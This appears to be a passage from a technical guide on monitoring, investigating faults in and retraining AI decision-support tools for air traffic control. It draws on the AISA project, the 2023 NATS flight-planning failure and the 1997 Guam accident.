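EASA expects the organisation seeking approval to define the thresholds, which add to the monitoring criteria already in the provider's safety assessment. Firms that supply data or forecasts must also set monitoring criteria for their own service.

Within the provider, safety engineers should propose the thresholds because they know how much error the assessment allows. The developer can explain how much the model's accuracy normally varies, and supervisors can say which restrictions are workable. The developer shouldn't set the thresholds alone, since it may have to do costly work after an alarm. A senior manager needs to approve the thresholds before launch, while nobody is under pressure to explain away a bad result.

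If the alarm threshold is too low, people learn to ignore the alarms. A centre that checks five measures in each of 20 sectors every week makes 100 comparisons. If it raises an alarm whenever a measure is 2 standard deviations worse than normal, chance alone will cause about two alarms a week. At 3 standard deviations, that falls to about one every seven weeks, but real drift has to be larger to raise an alarm.

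A longer evaluation period can make small changes easier to detect. Suppose 5% of a tool's conflict warnings are normally false, and the underlying rate rises to 8%. In a week with 200 warnings, engineers would expect 16 false ones instead of 10, a rise of about 2 standard deviations. Over four such weeks, they would expect 64 instead of 40, a rise of nearly 4. But controllers would also use the worse tool for three more weeks, so a measure linked to serious harm needs a shorter period and a lower threshold, even if that means more false alarms about the tool's performance.

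Each threshold also needs a named person, a deputy and a deadline. For instance, if false warnings reach 8% over four weeks, the safety engineer might have five working days to explain the rise. If they reach 15% in any week, supervisors might have to restrict the warnings in the affected sectors that day. The safety engineer would then investigate the cause with the developer.

Gaube and colleagues give a hospital example in which a senior radiologist audits diagnoses while clinical safety officers monitor drift. A control centre could divide the work similarly, with an experienced controller reviewing a sample of recommendations and a safety engineer tracking trends. The reviewer might notice that a technically safe turn would annoy the controller in the next sector, which accuracy measures would not show.

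In its 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA suggests that regulators ask how an organisation detects and manages degraded performance, data drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. A provider can answer well by naming its thresholds, the people responsible and the last time an alarm led to action.

### AISA, a monitor for other tools

Software can do some of this checking continuously. AISA, a European research project, built a prototype around a knowledge graph, a database that stores linked facts, such as a flight's current altitude and the altitude a controller has cleared it to. The system applies rules to draw conclusions from those facts. For example, if a flight has clearance to climb but its vertical speed is zero, the system can report that the pilot isn't following the instruction.

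The project also aimed to find out how far such reasoning could expose false estimates by machine-learning tools, according to the University of Linz's *AISA*. In CORDIS's *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness*, project coordinator Tomislav Radišić gives the example of a tool that reports a conflict when the facts in the graph suggest there is none.

*Novel Artificial Situational Awareness System is Comparable with Human Situational Awareness* (Samardžić, Radišić and colleagues, 2022) compared an artificial situational awareness system with 20 licensed en-route controllers at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control provider. The controllers handled simulated traffic in which the people playing the pilots sometimes deliberately disobeyed instructions. The researchers counted lapses by the controllers and the system in 20 of the 80 main exercises, chosen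 at random.

| What they had to notice or do | Cases | Controllers' lapses | System's lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| React when a flight doesn't follow its instructions | 458 | 18 | 0 |
| Transfer a flight to the next sector on time | 307 | 4 | 0 |
| Mark a flight as under control after its first call | 533 | 4 | 0 |
| Keep flights out of restricted airspace | 120 | 1 | 0 |
| Deal with conflicts | 78 | 16 | 10 |

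The comparison favours the system, which only had to detect a problem, while controllers had to act on it, usually within a time limit. A conflict counted as a controller's lapse if the short-term conflict alert went off. The controllers also worked without a planning colleague, on an unfamiliar simulator that lacked some of their usual safety nets. The figures therefore don't show that controllers miss a fifth of conflicts in real traffic.

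The system's perfect scores all come from checks that apply written rules to recorded facts. Those facts are reliable in a simulator, but in a control room, if nobody enters an instruction into the system, a pilot who follows it could appear to be disobeying. All 10 of the system's lapses came from its machine-learning module for detecting conflicts, whose predictions it passed on. Samardžić and colleagues say that the knowledge graph can track the module's performance, but they treat the module's accuracy as outside the paper's scope. So the comparison doesn't show how well the graph catches another tool's bad predictions, which is what a provider would most want it to do.

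Radišić told CORDIS that there were "no lapses in situational awareness", which fits the rule-based checks but not the conflict results. According to CORDIS's summary of the project's final results, the conflict module was 70% accurate, the project automated 46 of 57 chosen tasks, and the system took about 5 seconds to process one traffic situation, close to the refresh interval of a controller's display.

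Controllers generally disliked receiving the system's input as recorded speech because they expect only pilots to talk to them, and some found that the input came too early. They also judged their own awareness more critically when they knew about the system's awareness. The project concluded that the system should give warnings only for important, time-critical matters and show other information less intrusively. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership that funded AISA, says that much work remains to integrate the system's awareness with the controllers'.

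Many of the results from monitoring over months needn't go to controllers. A rule-based monitor could log every late radar track, contradictory altitude and breach of the operating conditions for engineers to read the next day. It is less suited to judging predictions, which engineers can do better by waiting ten minutes and comparing each prediction with the radar track.

### When records of the tool become records of its users

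Samardžić and colleagues say they did not rate the controllers. But their data include each controller's lapses, and their statistical test uses each controller's results separately. A manager with similar records from a live control room could rank staff by how often they override the tool, how long they take to respond and how many errors they miss.

Controllers have good reasons to object. An override rate is a poor measure of skill, as the example of the two groups shows, and ranking people by it would punish some of them for bad luck. If 40 controllers each see 500 recommendations and all have the same 8% chance of overriding any one of them, they will average 40 overrides each, but about one controller will reach 53 or more by chance. Staff who expect managers to use the figures against them may also hide their overrides, which would ruin the data for detecting drift.

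Privacy worries extend beyond control rooms. Aviation professionals surveyed by EASA named data protection and privacy among the risks of AI, and about two-thirds expressed reservations, according to Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*. EASA's 2024 guidance requires applicants to comply with data protection law, involve their data protection officer and tell users which personal data the system records. But telling controllers what a log contains doesn't settle what managers may do with it.

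If all identities were removed, engineers could no longer tell whether a change in the results came from a new roster or a worse tool. The provider could replace names with codes, have someone outside line management hold the key, and publish results only for groups. This offers limited protection in a small centre, where anyone with the roster can work out who was on duty at 3 a.m. The rules on who may open the records, and for what purpose, therefore matter more than the codes.

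The hardest case is a controller who approves every recommendation within a second. Managers can fairly argue that they have a duty to know about this, since she may be passing unsafe instructions to pilots. But she may also be fast because she solved each conflict before the tool responded. The provider could have a training specialist review a replay with her in confidence and arrange practice if she needs it, and could limit the use of these records for discipline to deliberate or reckless conduct. Managers and controllers' representatives should agree on that limit before the tool goes live, because controllers are unlikely to trust a promise made after the first bad result.

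## Finding the cause of a reported failure

Monthly figures can show that a tool is getting worse, but they may not reveal a fault that occurs only a few times a month. Investigators then depend on a controller noticing something odd and reporting it. Several people handle the report before anyone can identify the cause, and each of them can lose evidence that the next person needs.

### A turn that creates a second conflict

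One known failure of resolution tools, according to Gaube and colleagues, is a solution that removes one conflict but introduces another. A controller whom Fennedy and colleagues interviewed worried that AI advice could solve the immediate problem but "create new issues within 2–3 minutes".

In an invented case, an eastbound and a westbound jet are in conflict at 35,000 feet. At 14:20 the tool recommends that the eastbound jet turn right and fly directly to a waypoint. The new path crosses that of a northbound jet, which is at the same level and 56 miles from the crossing point. The tool predicts that the northbound jet will reach that point 90 seconds before the eastbound jet and that the two will stay at least 8.2 miles apart. The controller accepts the turn.

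It solves the original conflict, but the predicted distance to the northbound jet keeps shrinking, to 6.2 miles after three minutes and 5.5 after four. The controller tells the northbound jet to descend 1,000 feet, and no aircraft lose separation. If she had done nothing, the two jets would have passed 2.6 miles apart.

### From the console to the developer

The controller should write a note as soon as traffic allows, and before she goes home, while she remembers her reasons. It should record the time, the flights, the recommendation, what she did and what made her doubt the tool. Two lines are enough: "14:20, turn sent eastbound towards northbound. Northbound slower than predicted, so I descended it." If she suspects the wind data, she can say so, but she should keep that separate from what she saw.

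Some controllers in Fennedy and colleagues' interviews wanted software to help with reports. One said it is hard to put thoughts into words after a shock and suggested automatic transcripts and a visual playback. Two wanted to keep their own point of view in the report, and two noted that AI could write it in a way that protects them. The transcripts would help an investigator, but a report that software drafted to protect the controller might leave out the hesitation or misreading that explains what happened.

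A supervisor receives five reports in one afternoon. Three, from different sectors, describe northbound flights that were slower than the tool predicted. Another describes a flickering label, and the fifth describes a climb that looked too steep. The supervisor groups the first three, because filing all five under "bad recommendations" would hide the pattern. The supervisor then passes on the group and the other two reports separately, including the tool's version and anything unusual about the shift with each.

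The system engineer has to save the data before the system overwrites it. This includes the inputs exactly as the tool received them, the tool's settings, its outputs and intermediate calculations, and a recording of the controller's screen. Gaube and colleagues describe logs that nobody can alter afterwards. If the engineer fetches the wind forecast from a weather archive a week later, it may be a corrected file that the tool never used, and a replay with that file will show no fault. Restarting the tool can wipe its memory, so the engineer should copy the memory first if the supervisor can allow the time.

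The safety engineer leads the analysis. "The tool turned my jet into another one" is a fair complaint, but a developer can't test it. After comparing the logs with the radar tracks, the safety engineer might turn it into this specification:

> Between 13:40 and 15:25, the tool predicted ground speeds 50 to 70 knots too high for northbound flights above 30,000 feet. At 14:20 it predicted a minimum distance of 8.2 miles, but the radar tracks led to a minimum of 2.6 miles. If predicted ground speed differs from the speed on radar by more than 20 knots, the tool must withhold any recommendation that depends on that prediction.

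The specification now gives the developer a period, a group of flights, a measured error and a limit to test against. The limit depends on the spacing the tool aims for. An error of 20 knots over seven minutes amounts to 2.3 miles, which is tolerable if the tool aims to keep jets 8 miles apart but not if it aims for 5. The specification leaves open how to meet the limit. The safety engineer should read the specification back to the controller, because a precise description can still be of a different problem from the one she reported.

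The developer examines which wind data the tool used, what speeds it calculated, which other manoeuvres it evaluated and why it ranked this turn highest. The developer also checks whether the training data included similar traffic and what has changed since the previous version.

### The fault list

A fault at one stage of processing produces wrong results at every later stage. Investigators who check the stages in order are less likely to blame a component that worked properly on bad data.

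| Stage | Evidence that confirms a fault | Evidence that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | A recorded value disagrees with an independent source, and correcting it removes the error | The inputs match independent sources |
| Trajectory prediction | With correct inputs, predicted positions differ from later radar positions on flights whose instructions didn't change | Predicted and actual paths agree within the usual error |
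| Conflict detection | The tool's own predicted paths pass too close, but it flags nothing, or the reverse | Its warnings match its predicted paths |
| Resolution | The tool proposes a path although its own predictions put another aircraft too close | Its predictions showed the path clear of all traffic |
| Display | The screen recording differs from the output log, or the output appeared late | The right output appeared on time |
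| Human judgement | The controller had correct information and enough time, but chose an unsafe action | The information was missing, wrong or late |
| Coordination | Voice recordings reveal an agreement that never reached a colleague or the tool | Everyone involved worked from the same levels and routes |
| Procedure | Staff followed the rule and it led to the error, or no rule covered the case | A workable rule existed and covered the case |

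In the invented case, the engineers can quickly rule out several stages as the cause. The tool predicted 8.2 miles of separation, so there was no conflict for its detection function to flag and no grounds for its resolution function to reject the turn. The screen matched the log. No colleague had made an agreement that was unknown to the controller or missing from the tool.

Human judgement needs more care as a possible cause, because investigators can find a human decision to blame whenever a controller accepts a recommendation. The northbound jet's label showed a ground speed of 420 knots, but the tool never displayed the 480 knots it was using for its prediction, so the controller could not see the mismatch. A fair test is to show a few other controllers the recording up to 14:20, without telling them what happened next, and ask what they would do. If most accept the turn, a finding of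 "controller error" explains very little about why the failure happened.

That leaves input data, trajectory prediction and procedure as possible causes. Investigators should keep considering all three even after they find a fault in one, because a single event can have several causes.

### Replaying the case

Replay means running recorded traffic through the tool again, either unchanged or with one thing altered. Altering one thing shows what the tool would have done in other circumstances, and Gaube and colleagues want those who oversee a tool to have such counterfactual predictions. The engineers run four replays, all on the version in use that day.

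| Replay | Result | What it tells the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded wind | The tool recommends the same turn and again predicts 8.2 miles | The recording contains whatever produced the error |
| Corrected wind, nothing else changed | The tool predicts 3.6 miles for that turn, rejects it and proposes a descent | Without the wrong wind, the tool would not have made this recommendation |
| 600 similar cases with correct wind and strong headwinds | Six recommendations create a second conflict | The model is also at fault |
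| 600 similar cases with light winds | None creates a second conflict | The model's fault probably depends on strong headwinds |

The replay with the recorded wind reproduced the error, so the engineers can look for the cause by changing the inputs one at a time. If it had not, they would have had to look for something missing from the recording, such as the order in which messages arrived.

The northbound jet had an airspeed of 490 knots. The tool's wind data showed a 10-knot headwind, so the tool calculated a ground speed of 480 knots. Nearby aircraft had reported winds equivalent to a 70-knot headwind, which matches the 420-knot ground speed on radar. At that speed the jet needed eight minutes to reach the crossing point instead of seven, so it would have crossed only 30 seconds ahead of the eastbound jet.

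The system engineer finds one fault in the input data and another in procedure. The weather server had been resending the previous day's forecast since 13:40. An automatic check confirmed that a new file arrived on time but didn't read the date inside it, and no procedure required anyone to do so.

Correcting the wind removes the unsafe turn but leaves a second error to investigate. With the right wind, the tool still predicted 3.6 miles, when the actual tracks led to 2.6. It had calculated a ground speed of 430 knots instead of 420. That error was too small to matter in this case, but it could matter when a recommended path passes close to another aircraft.

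The engineers test this on the 600 similar cases and find six in which there was a second conflict. At the safety assessment's rate of 1 unsafe recommendation in 1,000, they would expect an average of 0.6 such cases, and chance would produce six or more in about one of every 25,000 samples of this size. In all six, the tool had predicted that the aircraft would be slightly more than 5 miles apart and had overestimated the speed of a jet flying into a strong headwind. The developer finds that most of the training data came from summer, when such winds are less common.

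Finding no failures in the 600 cases with light winds shows only that the failure rate there is probably below 1 in 200. The engineers also have to define "similar" before they see the results, since they could otherwise keep adjusting the definition until the model looked sound or broken.

Replay also cannot show what would have happened if the tool had given different advice. If it had proposed a descent instead of a turn, for example, pilots and controllers would have responded differently from how they did in the recording. Replay can establish what the tool would have advised, but testing the consequences of that advice requires a simulation.

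The people who have to agree on the cause may also have an interest in where the blame falls. The supplier would prefer to blame the wind feed, which the provider operates, while the provider might prefer to blame the model. The safety engineer can settle most of these disputes by recording each contributing fault, the replay or record that supports it, and any remaining disagreement. In this case, the agreed cause would be an old forecast that nobody's checks detected. The model's weakness in strong headwinds would be a separate finding, since it didn't cause this event but could cause another.

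### What interpretability tools add

Engineers can replay a failure only with the changes they think of. If a model has 40 inputs, they could change any one of the 40 or any of 780 pairs, so they need a way to choose which replays to run. Interpretability tools can help by estimating how much each input contributed to an output.

The ARTIMATION project tried three of these, SHAP, LIME and DALEX, on predictions of take-off delays. SHAP measures how much the model's prediction changes when an input is included, averaged over combinations of the other inputs. LIME fits a simpler model to the original model's predictions for cases similar to the one being explained. According to Fennedy and colleagues, the project showed the results as red bars for factors that increased the delay, green bars for those that reduced it, and a blue bar for the final prediction.

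For the northbound jet, a similar chart might show that wind reduced the predicted speed by 10 knots. An engineer who knew that a strong jet stream lay across the sector that afternoon would expect a reduction nearer 70 knots and would check the wind file, which could save days of work.

But the chart would look the same if the wind really had been light. It describes how the model used the values it received and can't show that one of them was a day old. Someone has to compare the inputs with actual conditions.

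Related inputs make the cause harder to identify. Strong headwinds are more common in winter, so a model that also receives the date may use it as a partial substitute for the wind. Two interpretability methods could then assign different amounts of influence to wind and date, and neither result would prove what the model relies on. One interviewed controller pointed out that an outcome might come from one variable, another, or a combination. Replaying the case with a different wind and the same date tests the wind's effect more directly.

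EASA separates operational explainability, for users, from development explainability, for designers and auditors. In an investigation, these tools provide development explainability. The engineers can use them to decide which replays to run, but shouldn't end the investigation just because a chart is persuasive.

### The UK flight-planning failure of August 28, 2023

The engineers in the invented case had days to work, but on August 28, 2023, a public holiday, NATS engineers had to find a fault while the stored flight data that British airspace depended on was going out of date. The system that failed was conventional software with no machine learning. The case is still useful because two detailed investigations documented the diagnosis minute by minute.

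The system, FPRSA-R, converts flight plans into a form that controllers' systems can use. That morning it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly and had to find where the flight would leave UK airspace. According to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel wrote for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, the obvious exit points were missing from the airline's original plan. The software therefore went on to search for DVL, the code for Deauville in France. It found DVL in the original plan, but there the code referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

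The flight appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it. The software stopped to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers. A backup system running the same software took over, processed the same flight plan and stopped too, all within about 20 seconds. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, but a typical busy hour has 700 to 800.

NATS has four levels of engineering support. Level 1 engineers are always on site, and each covers 50 to 60 systems. Level 2 engineers know about five systems each and were on call from home that day. Level 3 engineers are design experts with no on-call roster, and Level 4 is the manufacturer, in this case Frequentis Comsoft.

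| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems stop, and Level 1 begins checks |
| 08:59 | Level 1 tries to restart the software |
| 09:06 | Level 1 contacts the Level 2 engineer, who helps remotely |
| 10:12 | Remote options run out, and the Level 2 engineer agrees to come in |
| 11:00 | Limits on flights take effect |
| 11:47 | The Level 2 engineer arrives, delayed by road traffic |
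| 11:53 | The team contacts a Level 3 engineer; full restarts fail over the next 35 minutes |
| 12:26 | The team requests more detailed logs |
| 12:39 | The manufacturer joins a call |
| 12:58 | The manufacturer directs staff to isolate the problem message |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last limits on flights end |

The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, took 19 minutes to find a way round a problem that had lasted more than four hours. The two times are not a fair comparison, because NATS engineers had already ruled out several causes, and Frequentis Comsoft said this helped it work faster. The company also told the panel that NATS engineers could not reasonably have found the cause or the solution without its help.

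A mistaken belief about AMS-UK, the message system that passes flight plans to FPRSA-R, delayed the engineers most. Staff had created a "pause queue" to stop AMS-UK sending data, but it applied only to new messages. The faulty plan was in a separate "pending queue", and AMS-UK sent it again every time the two systems reconnected, so each restart of FPRSA-R failed. According to NATS, staff believed that AMS-UK was sending nothing, wrongly ruled out a single flight plan as the cause and looked for more complex faults inside FPRSA-R. They had excluded the input data, one of the causes on the fault list, without checking what was arriving.

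The logs didn't help the engineers correct their mistake. The software's first log entry recorded when it had stopped but didn't identify the flight plan involved. The Level 3 engineer later found the relevant message in the detailed logs but had never seen one like it. NATS had documented its individual systems thoroughly, but engineers had no readily available diagram of how the systems connected. NATS classed this gap as a minor finding, but the CAA panel classed it as major, and the course of the diagnosis supports the panel's view.

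The team followed the escalation procedure, which set few time limits and mostly had people finish one step before starting another. Nobody called Level 3 during the 95 minutes between the decision to bring in the Level 2 engineer and that engineer's arrival. The later steps, from calling Level 3 to isolating the message, took 65 minutes. If the team had started them at 10:12, it might have isolated the message at about 11:17 instead of 12:58. This estimate is rough because the later steps drew on what earlier attempts had ruled out, and NATS warns that briefing a supplier can distract engineers from repairs. But a rule such as "call the supplier after 60 minutes without a diagnosis" would have been a small burden compared with a failure that affected more than 700,000 passengers and others.

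The engineers could restore the service once they had isolated the message, even though nobody yet knew why it had stopped the software. Explaining the failure took much longer. NATS published a preliminary report on September 4 and installed a permanent correction on the night of September 18. The investigators then found that a NATS design document had covered duplicate waypoint names, but the manufacturer had missed that part of the logic when writing the code.

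Further tests in June 2024, after the panel had finished its report, showed that even that account was incomplete. The original 2018 software would have set the faulty plan aside for manual processing and carried on, because it contained a separate check that NATS hadn't known about. The manufacturer had substantially rewritten the software in 2021 for an airspace change, and the new version lacked the check. The panel reported the finding in an addendum, and the CAA published the final reports in November 2024, more than 14 months after the failure.

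Investigators of an AI tool should replay a failure on earlier versions as well as the current one. A retrained model can lose useful behaviour that nobody knew it had, and investigators can't find that loss by looking for missing code.

NATS and the panel also disagreed about what to learn from such a rare event. NATS stressed that the failure required six conditions at once, that the software had processed more than 15 million plans without meeting them, and that nobody can test every combination. The panel accepted that the combination was unlikely to recur but maintained that the system should have been able to quarantine a plan it couldn't process. The plan's rarity explains why the system failed on that day, but not why one plan could stop the system from processing all the others. The panel's argument is stronger for learned models, whose unusual inputs are even harder to list in advance.

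### Reporting law and protection for reporters

NATS ran its inquiry under just culture, in which an organisation doesn't punish people for honest mistakes but still acts on gross negligence and deliberate violations. It told interviewees that it was investigating the incident, not them as individuals, and the lead investigator thanked them for their openness. Engineers are more likely to admit that they misunderstood a queue if they won't lose their jobs for saying so.

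In the EU, Regulation 376/2014 gives this principle legal force. Controllers, engineers and other listed staff must report occurrences that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. The organisation then has 72 hours to notify the authority. If its analysis identifies a safety risk, it must send preliminary results within 30 days of the original report and, in principle, final results within three months. A complex fault can take longer to investigate, as the inquiry into the 2023 failure did. The UK has kept its own version of the regulation.

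The regulation also requires a voluntary reporting system for events outside the mandatory list. Employers may not penalise staff for what they report, and each organisation must consult staff representatives and adopt internal rules on just culture. This protection doesn't cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. National criminal law still applies, so a controller can't be certain that a report will never matter in court.

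FAA rules require American controllers to report certain events, such as losses of separation. Controllers can also report voluntarily through the Air Traffic Safety Action Program, where representatives of FAA management, the controllers' union and the FAA's safety oversight office review reports together. The FAA generally doesn't discipline controllers for events they report there, with exceptions such as criminal activity and deliberate falsification. The FAA's technical staff have a similar programme. NASA's separate Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names before publishing reports. Staff may trust NASA more than their employer, but safety engineers have more trouble finding the recordings that match an anonymous report.

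The invented case might not reach an investigator under any of these schemes. The controller prevented a loss of separation, and the tool never stopped working. Controllers routinely correct plans that aren't working, including their own, so she might reasonably see the descent as ordinary work and not report it.

The controller may also have other reasons not to report the problem. Writing a report takes time at the end of a tiring shift. She may expect someone to ask why she accepted the turn, fear punishment as some Zurich controllers did, or assume that the system has already logged the problem. She also has little reason to write another report if her last three brought no reply.

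When controllers don't report the errors they catch, a fault can stay hidden. Suppose controllers catch 42 of the hypothetical resolution tool's unsafe recommendations in a month, and one fault causes about ten of those. If controllers report one caught error in ten, the safety engineer receives about one report of that fault and has nothing to group it with. If they report half, the engineer receives about five.

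There is little public information on AI-related occurrences. The accounts of SMART, Aimee and DIRC discussed earlier cite no occurrence report from 2025 or 2026 that names the tool. Such reports may still exist, since authorities keep most reports confidential. A report might also record only a loss of separation, without mentioning that the controller's instruction began as a tool's recommendation. Providers could prevent this omission by adding a field to the report form for any tool that influenced the decision.

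A button beside each recommendation could also let controllers flag it in a second and save the surrounding data automatically. Safety engineers would then ask for a fuller account only when several flags share a feature. Controllers would probably stop using the button if they never heard what the engineers found, so the engineers should reply about each flag they investigate, even if the tool was right.

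## Retraining the model and returning it to service

Once investigators agree on a cause, the provider has to choose a remedy, and retraining is often not the best one. Gaube and colleagues list changes to the task, the staff and the organisation as alternatives to recalibrating, redesigning or retraining a tool. The main cause of the turn that created a second conflict was an old wind forecast, which retraining would not have corrected.

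### Choosing the remedy

| Remedy | What points to it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the data feed | Replaying the case with correct inputs removes the error | The fault can return unless someone also adds a check |
| Change a rule or threshold | The tool's calculation is nearly right but leaves too little margin | A setting that removes false alerts can also remove true ones |
| Change the display or procedure | The output was right, but people missed it, misread it or had no rule for using it | It works only if people change their habits |
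| Narrow the operating conditions | Errors cluster in conditions that the tool can detect | Controllers lose the tool in those conditions |
| Retrain the model | Errors persist with correct inputs, in traffic too common to exclude | Any output can change, including the good ones |

In the invented case, checking the date inside the wind file would catch the old forecast, but the model would still be weak in strong headwinds. Suppose that on a windy winter day, 300 of the tool's 2,000 recommendations involve a jet flying into a strong headwind, and 3 of those 300 are unsafe. Withholding all 300 would block the 3 unsafe ones. Raising the minimum predicted distance from 5 miles to 7 in those winds might block the same 3 while withholding only 40 recommendations in total, because in testing the tool failed only when it predicted slightly more than 5 miles. Engineers can test the new limit on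 recorded traffic within days, and a supervisor can explain it to controllers in a sentence.

Retraining adjusts weights throughout the model, so a correction for headwinds can alter its advice in calm weather, and engineers have to retest the whole model. Retraining can also introduce faults. If the developer retrains on data from months when the wind feed was often out of date, the model may learn to rely less on wind data, and its predictions could get worse once the feed is reliable.

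Retraining makes most sense when the training data lacked examples of traffic that the tool has to handle, such as a new aircraft type that makes up 5% of flights. Even then, the provider can immediately stop the tool making recommendations for that type, then retrain it over the next few months.

### The altered warning system at Guam

Changing one setting is quicker than retraining, but it can do just as much harm. On August 6, 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, hit high ground about 3 miles from Guam's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) gives the probable cause as the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach adequately and the other crew members' failure to monitor it. It also lists as a contributing factor the FAA's deliberate suppression of most of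 a low-altitude warning system on the ground and its failure to manage that system adequately.

The system, which did not use AI, compares an aircraft's actual and predicted altitude with a safe minimum and alerts the controller if either is too low. At Guam it originally covered a radius of 55 nautical miles. Controllers thought it gave many false alerts, and in 1993 FAA technicians evaluated new software that suppressed every alert within 54 nautical miles of the radar. That left alerts active only in a ring one nautical mile wide, less than 4% of the original area.

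The Guam facility submitted the change as a temporary solution, and the FAA's regional office approved it. The software went into operation in February 1995. That July, FAA evaluators recorded the suppression as an "informational" item, so nobody had to act on it. A new version in April 1996 kept the restriction, and a second evaluation in April 1997 didn't mention it. After the accident, the FAA couldn't tell investigators exactly why it had made the change.

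The FAA already knew that suppressing alerts could be dangerous. In 1989 a USAir jet approaching Kansas City struck transmission cables in an area where local settings suppressed alerts. The NTSB asked the FAA to keep such areas as small as possible, and the FAA amended its guidance. The NTSB closed the recommendation as acceptably resolved in January 1994, the same month the FAA's technical centre delivered the altered software to Guam.

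A simulation after the accident showed that the original settings would have produced an alert 64 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that this was enough time for the approach controller to call the tower, the tower to warn the crew and the crew to avoid the hill. The approach controller was not monitoring the flight, but the alert would have included a sound.

Seventeen days after the accident, the FAA restored full coverage with adjusted settings. About 18 nuisance alarms a day remained. This suggests that a more careful adjustment could have reduced the false alerts without giving up nearly all the protection. Evaluators of such a change should count the true alerts it removes as well as the false ones, for example by replaying past accidents and near misses with the new settings.

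An FAA review then found errors in the settings at other sites. Staff at three facilities had entered heights above the ground where the software expected heights above sea level, and at two of them this put the warning altitudes hundreds of feet too low. The reviewers recommended central control of the software's configuration. EASA lists configuration control as part of AI assurance in its 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities. For a learned model, that would mean recording each site's model version, training data and settings, and who approved them. Temporary changes also need an end date. If the suppression at Guam had expired every 90 days unless renewed, the FAA would have had to reconsider it several times before the accident.

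### The steps of retraining

If the provider does choose to retrain, the work passes through most of the roles that took part in finding the fault.

| Step | Who leads it | When it is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Select cases | Safety engineer and AI developer | The cases cover all the operating conditions, not only those of the failure |
| Label them | Expert controllers whom the provider chooses | The experts have settled or recorded their disagreements |
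| Train | AI developer | The developer has recorded the data, settings and version |
| Test | Safety engineer | The model passes on both old and new cases |
| Run unseen beside the old version | System engineer | Controllers and engineers have reviewed the differences |
| Approve | Senior manager, and the authority if it reviews the change | The people who accept the risk have signed |
| Brief controllers | Supervisor | Everyone on the roster knows what will change |
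| Release in stages | Supervisor and system engineer | The new version works in every sector, and the old one is ready to return |

To fix the headwind problem, the developer must train the model on the six known failures and hundreds of ordinary winter flights, including many that the old version got right. With only the six failures, the model could learn to avoid those particular turns instead of learning how headwinds affect speed.

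Before training starts, the safety engineer should set some of the cases aside for testing and keep them from the developer. Setting aside whole days is better than setting aside individual flights, because two jets that cross the same sector ten minutes apart fly in almost the same wind. If one is in the training data and the other is in the test, the test case is so similar to a training case that it inflates the model's score.

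The test has to include calm-weather cases, because a model can lose old abilities as it gains new ones. Suppose that on a windy day the old version makes 3 unsafe recommendations for aircraft in strong headwinds and 1 for the rest of the traffic. The new version cuts the headwind errors to one every two days but makes 4 errors a day elsewhere. The total rises from 4 a day to 4.5, although a test on headwinds alone would show a large improvement.

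### Why acceptance logs are poor labels

Gaube and colleagues describe developers analysing controllers' responses to find possible failures and retrain models. Every accepted or rejected recommendation is already in the log, which helps developers find cases to examine. A label records the right answer for a training example. A developer who labels every accepted recommendation correct and every rejected one wrong will train the model on many incorrect labels.

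In 30 days, the invented resolution tool makes 60,000 recommendations, of which 60 are unsafe. If controllers override 8% of the total and catch 70% of the unsafe ones, the log looks like this:

| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 55,182 | 18 | 55,200 |
| Rejected or changed | 4,758 | 42 | 4,800 |
| **Total** | **59,940** | **60** | **60,000** |

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the overridden recommendations were unsafe. In the other cases, a controller may have preferred a climb to a turn, had a better solution or been too busy to read the message before it expired. A model trained to avoid overrides would learn mostly about those preferences and busy periods.

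The 18 unsafe recommendations that controllers accepted are a worse problem because the log marks them as correct. They are probably also the most plausible errors, which controllers miss because of automation bias or because the screen shows the same wrong data that the tool used. Retraining on them teaches the model to repeat the errors that people are least likely to catch. If controllers accept the repeated errors too, the next log will contain more of them, again marked as correct.

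The log also doesn't record what would have happened if the controller had chosen differently. When a controller rejects a recommended turn and has the jet descend, the radar records only the descent, though the turn might have worked just as well. Even when she accepts the turn, its result is hard to interpret. In the second-conflict case, no aircraft lost separation because the controller stepped in. A program that labelled recommendations by whether separation was lost would mark that dangerous turn as a success.

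A model can pick up one centre's habits in the same way. Suppose controllers at one centre reject 30% of recommended climbs because the sector above them is usually full, while those at another reject 5%. A model trained on the first centre's log will favour turns. If the provider then installs it at the second centre, it may recommend a turn that takes 80 seconds to separate two jets when a climb would take 40. The second centre's controllers may accept the turns, which are safe if they come early enough, and training on those acceptances will make the next version favour turns even more.

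### Getting better labels

It helps to ask separately whether a recommendation was safe, whether it was workable and whether controllers liked it. Software can answer much of the first question by calculating how close the aircraft would have come to every other aircraft. Controllers who know the sector need to answer the second, because a turn that passes the distance check may still send a jet into airspace where the military is flying. Controllers' preferences can inform later design, but a recommendation should not count as an error just because they disliked it. The air navigation service provider should decide who answers each question, because a developer who made that decision would influence both the training and the standard for judging it.

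An expert panel can judge cases that a calculation can't settle. The members should see the traffic up to the moment of the recommendation, but not how the controller responded or what happened next. If three experts are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 97% of the time. But experts from the same centre may share a habit that leads them to the same mistakes. Voting then adds little, so the panel needs members from elsewhere. Panels also take a lot of time. Three people who spend five minutes on each of 600 cases need 150 hours in total.

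A simulation can show the outcome of an action nobody took. Engineers can run the same traffic once with the turn, once with a climb and once with neither, and label each run by the resulting distances between the aircraft. But if the simulator takes its climb rates from the same table as the tool, it will reproduce the tool's errors, and the engineers will label them as correct.

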